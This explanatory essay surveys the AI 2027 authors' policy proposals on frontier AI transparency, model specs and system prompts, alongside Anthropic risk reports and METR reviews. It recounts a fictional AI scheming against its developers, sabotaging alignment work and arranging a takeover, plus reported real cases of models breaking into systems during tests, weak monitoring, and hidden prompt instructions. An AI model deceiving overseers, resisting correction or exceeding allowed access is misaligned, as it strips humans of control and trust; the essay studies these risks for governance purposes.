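# The policy recommendations of the AI 2027 authors

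## What is AI 2027, and what did its authors recommend?

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The story runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s, and its central event is the automation of AI research, which speeds up AI progress enormously. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill almost all of humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, humans keep control of the technology, though at first only through a committee of at most twenty people.

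AI 2027 is a scenario written as a forecast. Its authors give their policy advice in other documents, published between 2024 and 2026. They recommend that the companies building the most capable AI models publish what their unreleased models can do, the rules they train models to follow, and their reasons for thinking the models are safe. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers. Since July 2026 they have gone much further, proposing that the United States and China together hold back superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) until 2040.

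### The authors and their method

Kokotajlo did governance and alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in 2024, worried that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and founded the AI Futures Project. In August 2021 he had written a forecast, shorter than AI 2027, that anticipated AI models that reason step by step in text, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader in 2025 could take the 2021 forecast for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. The forecast is public, so readers can check his assessment.

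Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when the scenario came out. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned the team's material into a story.

They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. The title refers to the single year in which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. Kokotajlo defines AGI as an AI system at least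 as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Their median estimates were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035, and they have revised them several times since.

### The plot up to the vote

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever American firm is ahead. The other American frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable models, trail it by three to nine months. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far less compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) needed to train and run AI models. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. It hopes to set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research themselves.

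AI 2027 measures this acceleration with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI doing research than with humans alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes a week and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress in one week. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its usual pace. So when the multiplier reaches 10, in June 2027, overall progress is only about five times faster than normal. A very high multiplier also cannot last. If human researchers would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI systems with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

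In early 2026, a model named Agent-1 gives OpenBrain its multiplier of 1.5. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. A month later, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The US government responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and places its own security staff at OpenBrain.

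Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because research also requires choosing good experiments and having the compute to run them. By June the company uses 6% of its compute to run Agent-3 for research work and 25% for experiments. The next model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and raises the multiplier to about 50.

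The authors mark the climb with four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of AI research, as well as the best human engineer, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
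| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The authors estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so at the slow end that year's events would take about five years.

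The danger in the story comes from misalignment, meaning that an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain has a model spec, a document describing how its models should behave. (OpenAI uses the same name; Anthropic calls its version a constitution.) The company trains each model on the spec but cannot look inside the model to check whether the training worked. The training fails with Agent-4. Most of it rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders cannot tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to advance AI research and treating the spec's other demands as a nuisance. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

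OpenBrain's researchers find hints that Agent-4 may be working against them. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to sabotage the work. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists. Amid the backlash, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee, through which company leaders and government officials jointly control OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4.

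### The two endings

In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. The company applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which within months becomes a trusted adviser to most of the senior people in the US government. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the President turns them down because America is winning. In 2028 both countries give their AI systems increasing control of industry and weapons. In 2029 they celebrate a peace agreement that their AI systems have actually made with each other, at humanity's expense. Consensus-1, a successor the two sides' systems designed together, releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

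In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is much less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70, and DeepCent begins to catch up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and move most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Diplomats discuss a treaty with China in December 2027 but reach no agreement.

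Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, but this time it does what its makers intend. It negotiates a settlement with China's AI, which is misaligned and betrays its own government. The authors leave open whether the Oversight Committee afterwards returns its power to elected institutions or keeps it.

### What counts as a recommendation

The authors tried hard to keep readers from mistaking the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for their own programme, which is an easy mistake to make. They write in the foreword that "AI 2027 is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they observe that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope that the prediction will fulfil itself. They deny doing this and add that they hope the events they depict never happen.

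AI 2027 explains its position on policy most fully in a box where the story splits into two branches. It says "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", but it does endorse one choice, slowing down rather than racing. It promises to publish other recommendations later, says they will be "quite different from what is depicted here", and links to an op-ed that gives an idea of them.

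The way they wrote the scenario helps explain their reasons. The slowdown branch begins in October 2027, with a misaligned system already at work inside the leading company and a rival close behind, and shows how people might still get out of that position. At the end of the branch, the authors call it their best guess at how humanity could muddle through, given luck, intense technical effort and virtuous people winning the power struggles. They admit that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. Kokotajlo called this supposedly good ending a "terrifying path" in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez.

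The scenario still matters for policy because the authors draw their reasons from it. When Kokotajlo argues elsewhere against developing AGI in secret, he cites the race ending as a warning about AI escaping human control and the slowdown ending as a warning about a few people gaining unprecedented power.

### The documents that contain the advice

The linked op-ed, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), predates the scenario. It appeared in Time on 15 October of that year, signed by Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier, and the op-ed set out what they could both support. Companies would announce when a model in development reaches a major new capability, and would publish their model specs and safety cases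 (structured arguments, with evidence, that a model will not cause catastrophic harm). Whistleblowers would get protections similar to those in the vetoed bill. Each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. Kokotajlo's four co-authors on *AI 2027* did not sign the op-ed, and because it covers only what he and Ball agreed on, it is better read as the least he wanted than as his full set of recommendations.

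Kokotajlo (2025) alone wrote *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, dated 18 April 2025. He had once thought that openness about AGI would fuel a race, but he now believed that the race was happening anyway and that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the most powerful systems were trustworthy. He endorsed the proposals he had made with Ball and added stronger ones, such as giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He called this his "current stab" at policy and was surer of the problem than of any particular solution.

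Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project published *What you can do about AI 2027*, which gives career advice and describes a world that is ready for an intelligence explosion. In that world, companies report how much AI is speeding up their research, and they don't build or deploy better models when the safety cases are too weak. The model spec is public, and so is the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a company gives a deployed model before any user writes to it. The United States and China coordinate, and inspectors and on-chip checks enforce their agreement. The post is written on behalf of the group, as "we", but it only outlines a goal and leaves detailed recommendations for governments and companies to the team's next project.

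In late 2025, Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation who had worked closely with the team, wrote the guest post *Early US policy priorities for AGI* for the team's blog. He warns that some proposals look great at first but fail once someone traces their effects through a concrete scenario. According to an introductory note, the post does not necessarily represent the organisation's views, although most of its employees tentatively agree with it. The note also includes a request that hostile readers wait a couple of months for a fuller "positive vision", which would give them better targets.

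That vision came out in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is another long scenario, but the group introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and as the least bad plan it knew of. Toby Tremlett (2026), who opened a discussion of it on an effective altruism forum, listed the six named authors: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Of the five *AI 2027* authors, only Alexander is missing, though he presented the plan to his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and called it "a wish list". No other set of recommendations has as many of the original authors' names on it or is as explicit about being advice, so where it differs from the earlier pieces, it is the best guide to what they now want.

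In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The letter ranks this plan above three fallbacks: a US government effort that uses its lead to work on safety (Plan B), a slowdown by the leading company (Plan C) and an unrestrained race (Plan D). The authors also propose "total research transparency", under which almost all frontier AI research would be public but model weights would stay secret.

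Plan A differs greatly from the 2025 slowdown ending. In that ending, the President merges five companies' computing power into one, and superintelligence arrives before any agreement with China. Plan A begins with the agreement, and Axios' *First look* (2026) lists "spreading power across more companies and countries" among the plan's aims.

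## What should companies disclose about models they have not released?

From the 2024 op-ed to Plan A, Kokotajlo and his various co-authors have asked AI companies to tell the public about their most capable models while those models are still internal. Companies already publish a fair amount about the models they sell, but Kokotajlo worries more about the months before a model goes on sale, when only a few of its developer's employees may know about the most capable system in the world. He gave his reasons at length in the 2025 essay against training AGI in secret, which the AI Futures Project published on its blog.

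### The argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. That delay does little harm while progress is slow. In *AI 2027*, though, OpenBrain takes only seven months, from January to August 2027, to go from a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress to one that does AI research better than any human. If the public learned about models seven months late, it would be debating one that was two generations old.

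Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to deliberately lengthen the delay before the public learns about it. They will fear a backlash, and they will fear that rivals will race harder in response. Privately, they may also fear being shut down. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut its funding. Kokotajlo also expects AGI to be easier to hide than earlier secret projects, because a company whose AI systems do the research needs fewer people who know about it. He admits, though, that a company could hardly conceal AGI that had to learn from millions of customers as it went along.

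A few dozen insiders would be left to judge whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects companies to bring in the President to protect themselves, because a President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it. A President who already knew about it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would consult few outside experts, since each of them could leak.

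In a podcast interview with Ball, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo described the kind of decision a small group inside an AI company would face. In his example, the company's monitors catch its best model being dishonest. The company already relies on the model for most of its research and would lose its lead if it stopped. Someone suggests penalising the model for every dishonest answer the monitors caught, then carrying on once they catch no more. This might make the model honest or teach it to hide its dishonesty better. Kokotajlo does not trust a few people with "massive conflicts of interest" to settle such a question in secret.

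Kokotajlo's main fear is that developers would fail to align a system without knowing it. Some alignment failures are tolerable because the system doesn't stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. Others lead the system to resist correction, and one such failure could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers. Kokotajlo thinks hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few failures of the second kind. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

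Successful alignment would bring a different danger, because the same small group would control an obedient superhuman system and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also imagines them facing a more ordinary temptation, to ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they made along the way.

He used to oppose openness because he expected someone to win the resulting race by cutting corners on safety, and he thought the best protection against abuse was for responsible people to reach AGI first. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public does not, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project before Congress did. And he came to doubt that even good people would resist the temptations of a chaotic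 period.

Kokotajlo also decided that his earlier view of openness was too crude, because a company can be open without releasing its model weights. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, scientists can study them and criticise the company's reasoning, and terrorists still don't get the weights.

### How the measures would work

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to state publicly that developing AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He intends the other measures to make that promise hard to break unnoticed.

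The simplest disclosure is a notice of a major new capability, which Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in Time. When a company first observed such a capability, it would disclose that the capability exists but not how it was achieved. The company's own safety plan would define what counts as major. Ball's example was Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic became convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would have to announce the change. A company without a published plan would have to write one. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company, which would inform the public about what AI can do without revealing who is ahead.

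The proposal measures the deadline for disclosure from when a company observes a capability. Companies have usually published safety information when they launch a product, and sometimes later or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI published no safety document for GPT-4.1.

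In the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo also proposed a public leaderboard. Once a company's models reached a certain score on certain benchmarks, the company would begin to publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. This would help outsiders judge whether progress is speeding up, which they could not do from a notice of a single event.

Kokotajlo wants each company to let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models through an online interface. They would not have access to the weights, and the company would monitor them heavily. Some would try to make the models misbehave so that the company could fix the faults, and others would use the models for alignment research. Kokotajlo estimates that his measures together would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to work on safety. If about thirty insiders do this work, 10,000 outsiders would be more than 300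 times as many people, though most would have less time for it and know the system less well.

The safety case is the most demanding document. In some other industries, the term means a rigorous argument that may include a numerical estimate of the risk, and critics accused Kokotajlo of "safety washing" because he uses it more loosely. He said in the interview that one paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, because the model was too dumb to take over anything. Later models might be able to fake good behaviour, so the company would have to describe its experiments and explain why the results count as evidence, and the safety case would grow to many pages.

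In the op-ed's version, no regulator would have to approve the safety case, and the company could redact sensitive parts. Kokotajlo expects readers to put pressure on the company. When the public raised a worry, the company's press office would ask the researchers for an answer, and the researchers would have to write one down. He would also let employees criticise the document publicly without clearing their posts with the company.

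His time at OpenAI helps explain why he cares so much about having the reasoning written down. He said in 2024 that the closest thing the company had to a technical plan for aligning AGI was a two- or three-page appendix to a research paper by its Superalignment team. Nearly everyone he talked to thought it probably would not work. He was still glad to have it, because outsiders could read it and point out the flaws.

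Ball and Kokotajlo support these measures for somewhat different reasons. Ball expects companies to govern themselves for the next few years and thinks a well-informed public will give them better incentives. Kokotajlo wants regulations that take decisions away from the companies, and he sees disclosure as a first step toward writing those regulations competently. Disclosure alone would leave the decisions with what he calls "the same tiny group of biased people", although more people would join the discussion.

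### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

Companies came close to giving such notices twice in late 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The announcement looks much like the notice proposed in the op-ed, because it named a capability and a threshold. But OpenAI made it while preparing a broad release, and the proposed notice would be due as soon as the company saw the capability.

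The second case began on 2 December, when three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that unnamed American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are based on different mathematics.

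For three days, then, the public had something like the anonymous notice that Kokotajlo and Ball had proposed in 2024, with the government making the announcement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compared the joint government notice, which found no immediate and widespread threat, with another that the NSA issued alone on the same day. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, and a bare notice gives readers no evidence for doing so.

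The companies' statement follows the op-ed's rule of disclosing the fact and withholding the method. It also omits which algorithms are weak, which models found the weaknesses and exactly when. There are good reasons not to name the algorithms. The names could help attackers, and the main remedy, switching to the new standards, works without them. But without the names, people have to guess which of their systems to fix first. Bitcoin, for example, relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove who authorised a payment, and the companies did not disclose whether the weaknesses affect it.

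The missing dates are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's proposal, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave notice on time. The statement places the discoveries "in recent months", so there was some delay, but it could have been closer to his three-month figure or his nine-month one, or shorter than both.

Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish the details and let other cryptographers check them. In December, with live systems at stake, readers had to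 rely on what the companies and officials said.

The Rupture Brief objected that only two companies and a few government officials now know which parts of the internet's cryptography are weak. That is close to the small circle Kokotajlo predicted in 2025. An important difference is that the public knows the discovery exists and can ask about it.

### What outsiders learned from Anthropic's safety case

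Anthropic has published documents much like the safety cases Kokotajlo wants. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people on their own initiative. Anthropic released it with an internal review and another by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. A paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, but by August 2026 such a document was 186 pages long.

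Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The section on misalignment divides its argument into eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop harm from milder kinds. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

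Anthropic's risk report contains some embarrassing admissions. In his *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, picked out several lapses, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, pointed out an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse. Critics can use these admissions to question Anthropic's safeguards, which is roughly what Kokotajlo hoped a published safety case would allow.

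METR's October review shows what a careful outsider can learn from such a document. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

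A safety case's reasoning matters more than its conclusion, because a case that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could have reached the right overall conclusion and still overrated the monitoring. Anthropic will need that monitoring most when its models become capable enough to do serious harm.

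For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second METR team had much deeper access and spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had publicly described its research as significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it would have led readers to think the figure was further below two.

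In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR's review in August, it found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth break-in, which Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

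So far, companies have offered deep access to a few people rather than supervised access to 10,000. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own on a small scale without human knowledge. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

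Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to the company and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work. Still, those few people could see internal data that 10,000 users of an online interface could not, so neither kind of access replaces the other.

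### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo's Manhattan Project analogy shows that a foreign government may learn a secret anyway. It applies less well to American competitors, who probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the project. A commenter on the AI Futures Project essay argued that his measures would speed up these competitors considerably. Internal results would show them which research directions work and help them attract investment, and they could train their own models on the better model's answers.

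Another commenter replied that the main question is whether a leading company would spend more on safety if its rivals were further behind. The commenter added that investors and people in the industry already have a good idea of what is happening, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. The critic found this partly persuasive but worried that information would flow from careful companies to reckless ones. The critic thought the disagreement might depend on how large the speed-up would be, but nobody offered an estimate.

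Some of these measures would help rivals more than others. A rival learns little from a notice except that something is possible, but it can copy a great deal if it has access to the model. Publishing safety arguments probably helps rivals least, and Kokotajlo warns that company leaders will exaggerate the harm from doing so. The team has since gone further by proposing "total research transparency" in Plan A, but as part of an agreement that slows everyone down.

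The risk of misuse comes mainly from the 10,000 researchers who would have access to unreleased models. Supporters point out that this group is small compared with the users of a released model. A company can screen requests automatically, limit how many each researcher sends and have people read roughly one in every thousand transcripts. Misuse is harder to detect with "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. When a safety researcher's work consists of making dangerous requests, a monitor has trouble telling research from abuse.

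The events of December strengthen this objection. After finding the cryptographic weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Kokotajlo's proposal covers "all models that we are still using internally", with no exception for a model that can break deployed cryptography. Adding one would be reasonable, perhaps by giving a small vetted group access first, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

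Ball himself did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public, both because of national security and because companies need to profit from their research. The op-ed therefore proposed that companies disclose a capability without the method behind it, and that they be allowed to make redactions. This protects commercial secrets but can also remove the most important evidence. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely.

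A company could also game the thresholds if its own safety plan sets when it must give a notice. It could rewrite the plan, choose easy tests or avoid running the ones it expects to trigger a notice. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders need to see the old and new versions and the results under both. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast interview, doubted that companies would follow the rules in good faith and wanted outside testers to check them, and Kokotajlo agreed. Protected whistleblowers could also report a company that hid a result.

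A more basic objection is that publicity may not spread power. One commenter argued that whoever decides a superintelligence's goals holds the power, and that telling the world about the project could simply prompt the President to seize it. Kokotajlo claims only that a takeover by a small group becomes less likely when the rest of society knows what is going on. I think even this claim is less secure than his case about misalignment. An outsider can help with misalignment by finding a fault, but to stop a group from seizing power, people also need some way to act on what they know.

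### Open questions

Nobody has settled what should trigger a notice. Companies can easily move thresholds they set themselves, and benchmark scores stop being informative once models reach the top of the scale, as had already happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026. Government thresholds would not necessarily be more open. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities. METR explained in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it prefers regular assessments of a whole company to reviews timed to a model's release. A fixed schedule is harder to game, but it could leave a new capability undisclosed until the next assessment. The cryptographic discoveries raise another possibility, that a company should report what its models have done, whatever they score.

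Measuring how much AI speeds up research is also hard. METR relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to the company's version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

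The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms, unlike these figures, but a rough conversion is possible. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the overall pace to 1.8 times normal. In the scenario, algorithms account for half of all progress, so the multiplier *m* satisfies (*m* + 1)/2 = 1.8, which makes it 2.6. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times normal, with the same 80% share, the multiplier is about 1.6.

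In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The higher result puts Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule in October 2026, and the lower one puts it at least half a year behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same assessment as putting Anthropic several months ahead. A rule requiring companies to publish "the speed-up" would have to specify which of these numbers to report.

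METR's practice partly addresses the problem of checking a safety case with parts missing. A reviewer reads the full version, then tells the public whether the company made redactions and whether the conclusions depend on them. In the November assessment, METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This shows readers where material is missing, but they still have to trust the reviewer's account of it, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

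## Why publish the rules a model is trained to follow?

The public can know what an unreleased model can do without knowing what its developer wants it to do. To make those intentions public, Kokotajlo and Ball asked companies to publish their model specs, and the AI Futures Project has since asked for system prompts too. The group thinks publication would make chatbots less biased today and later make it harder for one person to turn a company's AI systems into a private army.

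### How specs and system prompts work

*Make The Prompt Public*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, outlines how a company usually trains a model on its spec. The company writes down the values it wants the model to have, people and AI systems turn the spec into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, and the model is trained on them over weeks or months. If this works, the model follows those values in every conversation, whether or not anyone shows it the spec. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, companies may also have the model reason about the spec before answering, or grade its answers against the spec afterwards.

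A system prompt requires no training. The company places it at the start of each conversation, so one employee can rewrite it in an afternoon and change the answers that millions of people get that evening.

Something like this happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee. According to Grok, someone had added an instruction to its system prompt to treat the story as real and work it into answers "even if the query is unrelated". The essay warns that Grok may have made this text up, and that the instruction may have come through another tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have exposed it. After the incident, xAI published the prompt and promised to keep doing so, as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported.

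Grok's South Africa instruction was so clumsy that people noticed it. The AI Futures Project was more worried by an earlier instruction telling Grok not to mention Musk's role in spreading misinformation, because users rarely notice what a chatbot leaves out. Publishing the system prompt would expose such an instruction, but an executive could train the same bias into the model instead. The group therefore also wants the spec published, meaning the rules the model is trained to follow.

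### Three reasons for publishing

In their op-ed for Time, Kokotajlo and Ball argued first that a public spec lets users tell intended from unintended behaviour. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini image generator added Black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. Users could see that the pictures were absurd, but not whether Google had asked for them. The prompt contained a line asking for different genders and ethnicities, followed by an order not to reveal the guidelines. When a behaviour really is unintended, researchers can collect cases of it and study what went wrong in training. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its own spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), saying that readers can compare a surprising answer with the published text and see if it is "a bug or a feature".

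The second reason is that more readers find more faults, as with open-source software. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this. They gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between two principles, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. Their paper, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, reports that models broke the spec 5 to 13 times as often on queries where the twelve disagreed most. Looking for disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find badly written rules, but outsiders can only use it on a spec they can read.

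Kokotajlo and Ball considered their third reason the most important. They argued that as AI systems spread through the economy and government, people have a basic democratic right to know what goals and principles companies train those systems to follow. This argument does not depend on publication improving the models.

The AI Futures Project essay gives a practical reason why people should know a model's rules. More and more people will get their information, and perhaps their opinions, from AI. The essay imagines a sad user asking ChatGPT for comfort and being recommended a brand of antidepressant. OpenAI has since written in its spec that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The company could still break its word, but users who suspect that it has can now cite the published policy.

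Some passages are too dangerous to publish, such as a list of the bomb-making techniques a model must never mention. The essay proposes letting companies black out these passages if they explain why and have outside experts confirm that nothing else is hidden. It also suggests that any government with a large market could inform the whole world by requiring publication. This assumes that companies would not write a separate spec for that market.

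### Whom does the AI obey?

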